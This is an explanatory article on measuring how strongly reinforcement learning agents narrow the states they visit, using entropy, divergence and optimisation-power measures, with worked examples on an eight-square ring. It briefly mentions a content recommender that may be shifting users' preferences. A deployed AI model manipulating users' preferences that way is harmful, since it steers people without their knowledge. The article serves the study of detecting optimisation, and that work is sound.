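# Measuring how strongly reinforcement learning agents narrow the states they visit

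## What it means for an agent to narrow the states it visits

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding it for good results. Early in training, the agent acts almost at random. Later, it often keeps to a small part of the situations, or states, it could reach. For example, a simulated robot may settle into one gait, or a game-playing program may repeatedly steer matches into the same few kinds of position. An agent can also keep its surroundings within a narrow range, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Several measures of this narrowing exist, most of them from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. An evaluator can estimate many of them from a record of what the agent did.

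Interest in such numbers among people who study AI risk comes from an idea about optimisation. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed judging an optimiser by how improbable its results would be without it. The measure ranks the possible outcomes by how much the optimiser prefers them, then takes the probability that a random draw would do at least as well. The lower that probability, the stronger the optimiser, and a logarithm converts it to bits. For example, someone reordering the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, calls this "pushing against probability" and gives a more everyday example. An onlooker who knows nothing about farming watches a person read a manual and drive to a shop for an oddly shaped piece of metal. Some time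 later, a huge quantity of corn grows nearby. The onlooker never learns that there was a broken tractor, but can still tell from the corn that somebody was steering events towards a particular outcome.

Yudkowsky's measure needs the ranking, and an evaluator often has none. If thirty coin flips give a random-looking string, Yudkowsky asks, how does anyone know that no mind wanted exactly that string? The same problem arises in practice with AI systems. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions a content recommender that seems to be influencing its users' preferences, when nobody has a clear hypothesis about the direction. Narrowing could serve as a warning sign in such cases without the evaluator having to guess the goal first, because it depends only on how few states the agent ends up in, not on whether those states are good for anything. But many narrow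 things have no goal. A coin that always lands heads is as narrow as a coin can be, and Yudkowsky points out that "it always wants to come up heads" adds nothing to "it always comes up heads".

### The basic quantities

Suppose an agent moves around a ring of eight squares, numbered 0 to 7, with square 7 next to square 0. A *state* is a description of the agent's situation at one moment, at whatever level of detail the evaluator has chosen. Here the state is the number of the agent's square, so there are eight states. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. On the ring, the agent can move left (subtract one), stay, or move right (add one). A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. For example, one line of a policy might be "on square 3, go left with probability 0.9 and stay with probability 0.1".

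A *Markov decision process* combines the states and actions with a distribution of starting states and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone. If the ring were icy, "left" on square 3 might lead to square 2 with probability 0.8 and leave the agent on square 3 with probability 0.2. The usual definition, which Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) use in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, also includes a reward for each state and action and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. State entropy and related measures do not use the reward.

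The *occupancy distribution* is the share of time a policy spends in each state. It needs either a time window or a discount. With a discount, the share of state s is

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose an agent starts on square 2, steps to 1, steps to 0 and stays there. With γ = ½, the successive moments have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so the occupancy is ½ on square 2, ¼ on square 1 and ¼ on square 0. If we instead count only the first four moments and weight them equally, the occupancy is ¼ on square 2, ¼ on square 1 and ½ on square 0.

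*Entropy* is the spread of a distribution:

H(p) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Eight equally likely squares have 3 bits, a single certain square has 0, and the occupancy of ½, ¼ and ¼ has 1.5 bits, which is about as spread out as 2.8 equally likely squares. State entropy is the entropy of the occupancy distribution, and *narrowing* is the fall in state entropy relative to a stated comparison. The agent that walks from square 2 to square 0 has narrowed its states by 1.5 bits relative to a comparison of 3 bits.

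*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log₂ (p(s)/q(s))

The divergence of the occupancy ½, ¼ and ¼ from the uniform distribution over eight squares is 1.5 bits. This equals the narrowing because, as Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) note in *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, the divergence of any distribution from the uniform one is the logarithm of the number of states minus the entropy. The two quantities can differ when the comparison is with another distribution. For example, an agent that always stands on square 5 and another that always stands on square 2 are equally narrow, since both have zero entropy, but the divergence between them is infinite. The order of the two distributions also matters. Swapping p and q in the first example makes the divergence infinite, because the uniform distribution gives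 weight to squares that the agent never visits.

Lastly, *mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and the next state S′, it is H(S′) − H(S′|A), the uncertainty about the next state minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose an agent on a known square chooses left or right with equal probability. The mutual information between its action and its next square is 1 bit if it always moves the way it chose, and 0 if it moves left or right at random regardless of its choice. Empowerment, a measure of how much an agent could influence what follows, is a maximised version of mutual information.

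"The distribution over states" can mean two things. Occupancy pools the states visited over many moments, whereas Akshay and colleagues use the distribution at each single moment and require its entropy to stay low at every step after a warm-up period. One of their motivating examples is a model of drug absorption, in which each molecule moves randomly between states, but we can measure the share of all molecules in each state at a given time. The two distributions can have very different entropies. A traffic light on a fixed schedule has zero entropy at any given second, because the timetable determines its colour, but its occupancy over an hour covers all three colours.

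For a small, fully known process and a fixed policy, evaluators can compute the distribution at each step by multiplying matrices. Akshay and colleagues also proved that deciding even approximately how narrow a distribution *any* policy could maintain is NP-hard under randomised reductions, so no efficient method exists unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. It is therefore much easier to measure how far an agent has narrowed its states than how close it has come to the narrowest distribution possible.

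### Random actions and narrow states

"Entropy" in reinforcement learning most often means the entropy of actions, or how unpredictable the agent's choice is in a given state. Many training methods add a bonus for it to the reward. One of the most influential is Soft Actor–Critic, as Taricco (2026) recounts in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the different things researchers call entropy. Engineers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually track action entropy too, since each action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. State entropy is a different quantity. Hazan and colleagues made it a training objective in its own right, for agents that have no reward yet and should explore as evenly as they can.

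Taricco warns against inferring state entropy from action entropy or vice versa, because a policy can be random at every step and still remain in a small region, while a policy with little randomness at each step can produce varied behaviour. For example, a cleaning robot that follows one fixed loop over 64 floor tiles has no action entropy, because it always does the same thing on each tile, but it has 6 bits of state entropy. A second robot, confined to one tile, chooses uniformly at random between turning left, turning right and standing still. It has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of action entropy but no state entropy. The joint entropy of state and action equals the state entropy plus the average action entropy, but the total alone does not show how much comes from each.

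More randomness in an agent's actions does not always raise the entropy of the states it visits. Hazan and colleagues showed this with a process of six states, made up of a start, two middle squares and three end squares. The agent can reach the central end square from either middle square. In a reconstruction of their example, one policy goes left with probability ⅓. From the left square it always continues to the left end, and from the right square it chooses the centre or the right end with equal probability. It therefore reaches each end with probability ⅓, as does its mirror image. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities in each state gives a policy that goes left or right with equal probability and then continues outwards with probability ¾. It reaches the left, centre and right ends with probabilities ⅜, ¼ and ⅜. The expected action entropy, summed over the two steps, rises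 from 1.58 bits to 1.81, while the entropy of the end squares falls slightly, from 1.58 bits to 1.56.

Akshay and colleagues give a similar example, in which the agent needs some randomness in its actions to keep its states narrow. The process has four states, and the task is to keep the entropy of the state distribution below about 1.58 bits at every step. Both deterministic policies fail, but a policy that takes the first action with probability 0.7 succeeds.

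The difference between action entropy and state entropy also shows in trained agents. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) trained some agents on a simulated manipulation task with a bonus for action entropy and others with a bonus for state entropy, then placed an obstacle on the best path. The agents rewarded for action entropy typically learned a single dominant route with some noise around it, which fails when something blocks that route. The agents rewarded for state entropy had spread their visits over several good routes and often got round the obstacle. State entropy is therefore the relevant measure of how strongly an agent confines itself, since high action entropy in a training log is no evidence that the agent visits a wide range of states.

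### Optimising systems

State entropy describes the states an agent visited. The most developed informal account of optimisation, *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020), also covers what would have happened if someone had interfered. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a broad set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way.

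Flint's opening example is a program that computes the square root of two by starting from a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce an error. Somebody can break in while the program is running and overwrite the current guess with another number, and the program will still arrive at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after that kind of treatment. Builders working from a blueprint have the same property: if an intruder knocks down a wall at night, they put it up again in the morning. Billiard balls do not. They also come to rest, but moving one of them in mid-course changes where they all stop, so there is no fixed small set to which they return. A satellite fails as well, since a push puts it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to go back to the old one. (Later in the essay Flint offers the satellite as an example of a stable loop inside a target set. The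 two remarks do not fit together, and the first is the right one.)

Optimisation in this sense comes in degrees. A ball in a valley is a weak optimising system because it rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts, even after a nudge. A barrier across the slope would stop it, but a capable robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over. With the robot, the system has the same target but withstands many more kinds of disturbance. Flint calls this robustness and describes two other properties, duality and retargetability. Duality is the extent to which an observer can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it works on, which is easy with a robot and a vase and impossible with a tree. Retargetability is the extent to which a tiny change can give the system a different target. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it send the ball somewhere else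 just as reliably, but no tiny change would do this for a ball in a valley without a robot.

State entropy captures only half of this definition. When a system moves from a broad set of starting states to a small set of target states, the entropy of its state distribution falls between the first moment and some later one. Robustness can't be measured from a log of undisturbed behaviour, so the evaluator has to disturb the system. The clause about disturbances is useful for measurement because the basin is rarely known in advance, and evaluators find its edge by pushing the system. A mathematician might still call the clause redundant, since a push that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it a new starting point there. Flint acknowledges that the idea is close to the attractor of dynamical systems theory.

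The research group Dovetail writes in *Defining optimization* that no formal definition of an optimising system is currently accepted, and that this matters because the danger from powerful AI comes from its ability to optimise its environment strongly. Dovetail's list of difficult cases includes the trivial target, where someone says after the fact that a system was optimising for exactly what it did. Another is a very simple attractor, such as the ball in the valley, which few people would call an optimiser. Dovetail accepts it as one but is more interested in agents. A third is a bottle cap, which confines water but which no one would call an optimiser.

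Attempts at a formula have also run into problems. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) examines ways of scoring optimisation that account for how much better one outcome is than another, and finds none satisfactory. Adding a disastrous outcome to the list can make one candidate score arbitrarily low, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal pursuit can be measured objectively. They argue that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system, and that the model already depends on someone's decision about what counts as a goal, such as this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger.

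Their argument is a reason not to infer a goal directly from a number. It is weaker against measuring narrowing, because saying that an agent narrows the states it visits doesn't attribute a goal to it. Once an evaluator has fixed the states, the time window and the comparison, the fall in entropy is a fact about behaviour that two people can compute and agree on. Whether that fall is a sign of optimisation is a separate question, and answering it requires cases where the answer is already known.

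### Five cases on a ring

The ring of eight squares provides such cases and is small enough to check every figure by hand. The agent starts on a square chosen uniformly at random, so the starting distribution has 3 bits of entropy, the maximum for eight states. In the first four cases, every action succeeds. The table's last column shows six steps from square 5 for each case.

| Case | What happens at each step | Squares visited from square 5 |
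|---|---|---|
| Random walker | The agent goes left, stays or goes right, with probability ⅓ each | for instance 5, 4, 4, 5, 6, 5, 5 |
| Goal-seeker | The agent takes the shorter way to square 0 and stays there | 5, 6, 7, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Circler | The agent always goes right | 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Two-square cycler | The agent takes the shorter way to square 0, then alternates between squares 0 and 1 | 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
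| Tilted ring | The ring carries the agent the shorter way to square 0 and holds it there, whatever action the agent picks | 5, 6, 7, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Square 4 is four steps from square 0 in either direction, and all three cases that head for square 0 break the tie by going right. The goal-seeker therefore reaches square 0 in at most four steps. None of the policies needs a memory. Even the two-square cycler chooses each move from its current square alone, going right from square 0 and taking the shorter way back to it from any other square.

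The circler and the two-square cycler both repeat a regular loop forever, but the circler visits every square of the ring and the cycler visits only two. Unlike the other four cases, the tilted ring is defined by its environment and leaves the policy open. A random walker placed on it slides to square 0 through the same squares, in the same order, as a goal-seeker would. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse in the same situation, in a maze where a black hole has replaced the cheese. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it turns, so an observer couldn't tell whether it was looking for the hole or wandering about.

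## Choosing the states, the time window and the comparison

The goal-seeker on the ring starts on any of eight squares and ends on one, so it narrows its states by 3 bits. That figure depends on what the evaluator records as the state, when they measure the entropy, and what they compare it with. Other reasonable choices would give 2 bits of narrowing, or none, for the same walk to square 0.

### The state description

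Suppose the evaluator records only which pair of neighbouring squares the agent is on: 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 or 6–7. A uniform start now has 2 bits of entropy. The goal-seeker and the two-square cycler both end in the pair 0–1, so both narrow their states by the same amount, 2 bits. If the pairs are 7–0, 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 instead, the cycler changes pairs at every step. Its final entropy is then 1 bit, so it narrows its states by only 1 bit, while the goal-seeker still narrows its states by 2.

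A more detailed description of the state can make the narrowing disappear. If the state includes the agent's starting square, the eight starts stay distinct, and the goal-seeker still has 3 bits of entropy when it is on square 0. Adding a clock to the state doesn't change the entropy at a single moment, because the clock shows the same time in every run. Over a window, however, the clock makes every step a new state, so an agent that stands still for 1,024 steps has 10 bits of entropy.

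The amount of narrowing measured depends on which variables are included in the state. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that may be in either of two positions, and someone who forces it into one of them. This removes one bit of uncertainty from the switch, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to go somewhere else, for instance into a photon of waste heat. People call the result an improvement because they care about the switch and not about the photon. A description that covered everything would show no narrowing. Similarly, a robot arm that always returns a cup to the same spot, by a different motion each time, is narrow in cup position and wide in joint angles. Ashlag and colleagues' method can take the entropy over the raw state, selected features of it, or a compressed encoding.

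Positions and angles are continuous, and the usual formula for a continuous quantity, differential entropy, replaces the sum with an integral over the probability density:

h(p) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx

The value of differential entropy depends on the units. If a robot is equally likely to be anywhere in an 8-metre corridor, its differential entropy is 3 bits with position in metres, 9.6 bits in centimetres and −7.0 bits in kilometres. If the robot later becomes equally likely to be anywhere in a 1-metre stretch and never leaves it, each figure falls by 3 bits, so the measured narrowing is the same in all three units.

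Using a logarithmic scale can even reverse the direction of the result. Suppose an agent controls a loudspeaker whose sound intensity is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2 units at first, and between 4 and 6 later. The range has doubled, so the entropy has risen by 1 bit. Measured in decibels, however, the range has shrunk from 3.0 to 1.8, and the entropy has fallen by about three quarters of a bit.

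Cutting the range into bins gives ordinary entropy again, but the result depends on the bin width. Suppose the robot in the corridor ends up somewhere in a 10-centimetre stretch. The measured narrowing is 3 bits with 1-metre bins and 6.3 bits with 10-centimetre bins. It is still 6.3 bits with 1-centimetre bins, because the finer bins raise the initial and final entropy equally. If the robot stopped at an exact point instead, the measured narrowing would grow by one bit each time the evaluator halved the bin width, without limit.

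Kullback–Leibler divergence (relative entropy) from a reference distribution doesn't change when the state variables are rescaled, because rescaling multiplies both densities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. But it does require choosing a reference. The discussion of *bridging expected utility maximization and optimization*, a 2022 essay that tries to connect decision theory with Flint's optimising systems, points out that differential entropy depends on the choice of coordinates and relative entropy on the choice of an underlying measure. Neither provides a notion of size that is intrinsic to the space.

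### The time window

A circler that starts on a known square has 0 bits of entropy at every moment, because its position is predictable, but 3 bits over a full lap. The table gives the entropy, in bits, for each case on the ring. The random walker's figures are limits that it approaches over time.

| Case | One late moment, uniform start | One late moment, start on square 5 | Share of time over one long run |
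|---|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Goal-seeker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circler | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Two-square cycler | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tilted ring | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two-square cycler has 1 bit at a late moment because half the squares are an even number of steps from square 0 and half are an odd number, so half the runs are on square 0 and half are on square 1. Late-time narrowing relative to the 3 bits of the uniform start is therefore 3 bits for the goal-seeker and the tilted ring, 2 for the two-square cycler, and 0 for the circler and the random walker.

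"Late" here means after four or more steps. The goal-seeker's narrowing is 0.59 bits after one step, 1.45 after two, 2.46 after three and 3 after four. Few real environments have such a clear finishing time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a 2024 essay on measuring optimisation by a ranking of states, finds no natural choice of horizon, and notes that waiting until the behaviour converges still requires choosing a test of convergence. A discount factor is also a free choice. The walk from square 2 to square 0 has 1.5 bits of occupancy entropy with γ = 0.5, 0.89 bits with γ = 0.9 and 0.16 bits with γ = 0.99, because a higher γ gives more weight to the time the agent spends on square 0.

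An evaluator with many runs must also decide whether to pool them before calculating the entropy. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) describes an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. Without memory, its best strategy is to choose a room at random, explore it, return to the middle and choose at random again. Pooled over many runs, its visits cover both rooms evenly. But if each room is equally likely at each choice, the agent explores the same room twice in half the runs, and each of those runs has about 1 bit less entropy than the pool. An agent with memory could explore each room once in every run.

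The average entropy of single runs cannot exceed the entropy of the pooled runs, and the gap can be as large as the pooled entropy itself. For example, if agents start uniformly across eight squares and never move, their pooled entropy is 3 bits, although every single run has zero entropy. Pooling also hides whether a policy uses memory. Mutti and colleagues restate a known theorem that for any policy with memory, there is another that depends only on the current state and the time and has exactly the same pooled distribution.

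An evaluator faces the same decision when testing an agent in several environments. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyzes a world with a start state and two end states. The action TEST always leads to the same end state, which is determined by a hidden fact about the world. The action RANDOM leads to either end state with equal probability. After either action, the agent stays in the end state permanently. With γ = ½, an agent that chooses TEST has 1 bit of occupancy entropy in either version of the world, and an agent that chooses RANDOM has 1.5 bits. The paper calculates the entropy separately for each version. If an evaluator first averaged the occupancies over two equally likely versions, TEST would also get 1.5 bits, and the measure would not distinguish an agent that is fully predictable in each version from one that chooses RANDOM.

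### The comparison

The starting distribution is the easiest comparison to make, since it needs no extra runs. However, it attributes to the agent everything that the environment does by itself. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a test environment for unwanted side effects, raises this objection. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate it with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it unless the agent interferes. Compared with the start, the missing dish counts as a change, though the agent didn't cause it. Attributing the tilted ring's 3 bits to the agent is the same mistake.

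Another option is to run the same environment with an agent that does nothing. This can mean that the agent is never switched on or that it keeps choosing a do-nothing action, which is the version Krakovna and colleagues use. The two can differ, since a robot that stands still may be blocking a doorway. If the environment involves chance, inaction leads to a range of states, so *SafeLife 1.0* uses the distribution of those states as its baseline. On the tilted ring, an agent that does nothing slides to square 0 like any other, so the narrowing relative to it is 0.

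Krakovna and colleagues prefer a stepwise version, in which the comparison follows the agent up to the previous step and then does nothing for the latest one. They designed it for penalties during training, where penalising differences from an agent that never acted can lead to perverse behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the agent. When used to measure narrowing, the stepwise comparison scores each step separately. From a uniform start, the goal-seeker gets 0.59, 0.86, 1.01 and 0.54 bits for its first four steps, a total of 3 bits, and zero for staying on square 0 afterwards.

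Random action is another common comparison. MacDermott and colleagues use it as the zero point of maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better a goal predicts an agent's choices than uniform chance does. For a goal-seeker that starts on square 5, the late-time narrowing is 3 bits relative to a random walker, but 0 relative to the starting distribution or to an agent that stays put. In a large environment, though, a random walker's own distribution is narrow. After 100 steps from the middle of a corridor of 1,000 squares, its entropy is about 5.1 bits, compared with almost 10 for an even spread. A trained agent that travelled the whole corridor could easily have more entropy than the random walker, and its narrowing would then be negative.

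Comparing a trained model with the same model before training isolates what the training changed. But an untrained network doesn't necessarily behave randomly. If its initial weights make it stay put on every square, the entropy of its states from a known start is already 0 bits, and training cannot narrow them further. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* allows any fixed reference agent as the baseline, such as last year's model or a human operator. An evaluator can also compare the agent with a replay of its recorded actions, which no longer respond to events. This helps separate goal pursuit from passive settling.

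### Entropy difference and divergence

With the comparison distribution q in hand, the evaluator can subtract entropies or compute a divergence. As noted earlier, the two agree if q is uniform over N states. The proof takes one line:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log₂ (p(s) / (1/N)) = log₂ N + Σ p(s) log₂ p(s) = log₂ N − H(p)

The divergence from an earlier distribution can be large even when entropy has not changed and both distributions cover the same states. Suppose a robot spends 97% of its time in the north-west corner of a room and 1% in each of the other corners. After retraining, it spends 97% of its time in the south-east corner and 1% in each of the others. The entropy of its state distribution is 0.24 bits before and after, so it has not narrowed the states it visits, but the new distribution has a divergence of 6.3 bits from the old one.

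Divergence is also positive when an agent spreads out. If the retrained robot divided its time equally among the four corners, its entropy would rise by 1.76 bits, and the divergence from the old distribution would be 3.0 bits. A large divergence therefore shows that the agent's behaviour has changed a great deal, but only the difference in entropy shows whether it has narrowed.

### Adding a preference

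Neither quantity depends on whether the agent ended up anywhere good. Yudkowsky's measure does. For an outcome x and a default distribution p, it is

bits(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), summed over all outcomes y at least as good as x

Suppose squares nearer to 0 are better and the default is uniform. The goal-seeker gets 3 bits, the same as its narrowing. The two-square cycler gets 3 bits on square 0 and 1.42 on square 1, which ties with square 7, so it averages 2.21. If squares further from 0 are better, the goal-seeker gets 0 bits for the same behaviour. Under the first ranking, the random walker does no better than the default but still averages 0.95 bits, because the measure gives every outcome except the worst a positive score.

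A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected to using the number of bits as evidence that an optimiser is present. If any optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* one, even though the chance of doing that well by luck is only 1 in 1,024. To weigh the evidence, an observer also needs to know how probable that outcome would be if an optimiser were present.

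*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out another limitation of rankings: they are not enough to choose between gambles, such as a certain second-best outcome and an even chance of the best and the third-best. Averaging Yudkowsky's bits does give an answer, but only by treating the bits as a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. The bits may not match the agent's actual utilities. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Achieving the middle one for certain scores 0.58 bits and has a utility of 3, while an even chance of the worst and the best scores 0.79 bits but has an expected utility of only 2.

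Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, starts from utilities instead. An efficient code gives short descriptions to states that its designer considers likely. The idea is to design the code for a world in which good states are likely, with

m(x) proportional to 2^(αu(x))

where u is the utility and α is any positive number. A state x then takes −log₂ m(x) bits to describe, so the better the state, the shorter its description. Maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average length of the description, and one could measure optimisation by the bits it saves.

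On the ring, let the utility of a square be minus its distance from square 0, and let α = 1. The average description takes 3.49 bits at the uniform start and 1.49 bits once the goal-seeker has arrived, a saving of 2 bits. The saving is 4 bits with α = 2 and 20 bits with α = 10, even though 3 bits are enough to name any square on the ring. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains that the number of bits saved equals the gain in utility multiplied by α. Doubling all the utilities leaves every decision the same, so a utility function has no natural unit, and therefore neither does the number of bits.

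The description-length approach is more useful for showing how narrowing relates to utility. The average length is the sum of the state entropy, H(p), and the divergence from the distribution behind the code, D(p‖m). With α = 1, the goal-seeker lowers the entropy from 3 bits to 0 and raises the divergence from 0.49 bits to 1.49, which gives the net saving of 2 bits. Wentworth interprets lowering the entropy as making the world more predictable, and lowering the divergence as making it look like a particular model. A measure of narrowing includes only the entropy term.

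Narrowing need not grow steadily with optimisation strength. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as a rule that takes an initial distribution, a value function and an optimising power k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged. As k grows, the expected value never falls, and the probability concentrates on the states of highest value. One of the paper's examples, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies the probability of each state by e^(k × value) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are two states, with values 0 and 1, and the worse one starts with a probability of 0.9. The entropy starts at 0.47 bits, rises to 1 bit at k ≈ 2.2, when the states are equally likely, and then falls towards 0. An evaluator who measured narrowing only as the fall in entropy would record a negative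 figure at k ≈ 2.2, even though the optimiser had raised the probability of the better state from 0.1 to 0.5.

### What a utility-based measure cannot do

In a sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the same researchers wrote down what they wanted from a utility-based measure. It takes the default distribution, the distribution that results from an action, and the utility function, and it should meet six conditions:

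- Small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
- Adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference.
- The score is zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- The score of a random mixture of two results is the matching average of their scores.

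A seventh, informal condition was that the measure should be interesting and not weird. A short proof shows that these conditions conflict. The condition on mixtures means that the measure must be an average of scores given to individual outcomes. Because a gamble with higher expected utility must always measure higher, the average score ranks gambles as expected utility does. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the score must be the utility function, apart from a choice of unit and zero point. The zero condition places the zero point at the default's expected utility, so the measure must be the gain in expected utility over the default, in some unit.

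Such measures exist. One divides the gain by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes, and gives the goal-seeker 0.5, the two-square cycler 0.375 and the circler 0. But it adds little to expected utility, so the result is an impossibility only if the seventh condition is included. The researchers left open whether a subtler choice of unit might be interesting.

Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the condition on mixtures. His measure is the smallest divergence D(p‖p′) between the default distribution p and any distribution p′ whose expected utility is at least as high as the one the optimiser achieved. An agent therefore gets no credit for changing the world more than that utility requires. A matching formula gives negative scores to agents that make things worse, and the combined measure meets the other five conditions. On the ring, the goal-seeker's score is infinite,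 because only a distribution that puts all its probability on square 0 is as good, and the uniform default gives some probability to the other squares. If the two distributions in the divergence were swapped, the score would be 3 bits.

Some readers questioned the conditions. One gave the example of a person who wants as much income as possible and could either take a menial job or commit a robbery and get away with it. Under those conditions, the job must score higher if it pays more, even though the robbery is much harder to pull off. Measuring how good a result is may therefore be different from measuring how hard it was to bring about.

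### Facts about the system or beliefs of the observer

Every measure here except raw entropy needs a default or comparison distribution. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that if this distribution is an observer's expectation, then learning how an agent works makes its results less surprising and therefore less optimised, so someone who knew everything would see no optimisers. The reply was that surprise should be measured against what an observer would expect if no optimiser were present, and learning about the optimiser doesn't change that expectation.

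The test case was a robot that tidies a room. If an observer believes that a messy room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, and the robot tidies it, the optimisation is worth 11 bits. The number of bits rises if the observer becomes more certain that the room would have stayed messy, and it does not reflect any doubt about the robot. Critics still objected that a world without the robot exists only in the observer's mind. *bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* agrees, holding that both the probabilities and the set of possible states belong to an observer's model. The essay accepts that the measure therefore depends on the observer, because its aim is to find out when thinking of something as an optimiser helps people predict it.

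The defenders' best answer was to set up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without it, and record what happens each time. This works well for reinforcement learning, where an evaluator can usually reset a simulator and run it again with another policy. The default is then a frequency that anyone can check. The evaluator still has to choose the comparison policy, but this means choosing which question to ask.

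Experiments also help with another complaint from the same discussion, which imagines two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world, and the other delivers a taco. Counting over all conceivable worlds gives the first press vastly more bits than the second. Compared with an agent that presses a button at random, the first press gets 1 bit and the second gets 0. The figure still depends on the surroundings, as the critics said it would, because getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley. It describes an agent in a particular environment and shouldn't be expected to carry over to a different one.

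Experiments can't always supply the whole comparison. If an evaluator leaves the messy room alone 100 times and never finds it tidy, the data support a claim of at least 5 bits, at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 11 bits would take thousands more trials or a model of how rooms become tidy, and using a model would again make the result depend on the observer's beliefs. For an event that nobody can repeat, such as the effect of a widely used recommender on a country's politics, almost the whole comparison has to come from a model.

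## Estimating state entropy and what trained agents show

A reader can work out the probabilities for the ring of eight squares by hand. For a trained agent in a video game or robot simulator, an evaluator usually has only a record of the states the agent visited, and has to estimate the entropy from that.

### Counting visits

The simplest method is to count. If Nₛ of the N steps in a record are visits to state s, its estimated share is Nₛ/N, and the entropy formula turns the shares into bits. The result tends to be too low, because chance leaves some states out of the record and makes others look more common than they are. A standard correction, due to Miller and Madow, adds

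(K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where K is the number of different states in the record.

The correction assumes that the N visits are independent draws, but successive steps of one run are not. A goal-seeker that starts on square 5 always visits 5, 6, 7, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Its entropy over those eight steps is 1.55 bits, and the correction would wrongly raise it to 1.82. Hazan and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling many separate runs. They estimate the distribution at each step across the runs, then average over the steps, weighting them by the discount. The runs don't need to be long, because with γ = 0.99 everything after the first 458 steps carries only 1% of the weight.

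They also use a known bound on the counting error. For m independent draws from d states, the errors in the states' estimated shares add up to at most √(8d ln(2d/δ)/m) with probability 1 − δ. With 1,024 states, guaranteeing a total error below 0.1 with 95% probability would take 8.7 million draws. The bound covers the worst case, and far fewer draws often give a good estimate of the entropy.

### How a short run imitates narrowing

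A run of 64 steps contains at most 64 different states, so the entropy estimated from its visit counts cannot exceed log₂ 64 = 6 bits. If the agent visits 1,024 states equally often, its true entropy is 10 bits, and an evaluator who compares the two figures will wrongly report 4 bits of narrowing. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the same limit on a run's entropy in a proof about language-model agents in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*.

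The table shows the average result, in bits, for independent draws from 1,024 equally likely states.

| Steps recorded | Entropy from counts | With the correction | False narrowing that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.94 | 6.63 | 3.37 |
| 1,024 | 9.17 | 9.63 | 0.37 |
| 10,240 | 9.93 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

The correction works well once most states appear in the record several times. With 64 steps, it closes less than a fifth of the gap.

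A longer run reveals the error, because the estimate keeps climbing. An evaluator who can't collect more data can instead compare estimates from shorter samples of the existing record. For the agent with 1,024 states, random samples of 16, 32 and 64 steps give 3.99, 4.97 and 5.94 bits on average. The estimate rises by almost a full bit with each doubling, so the sample length is determining the result. At the same sample sizes, an agent that visits only eight squares, equally often, gives about 2.6, 2.8 and 2.9 bits, levelling off near the true value of 3.

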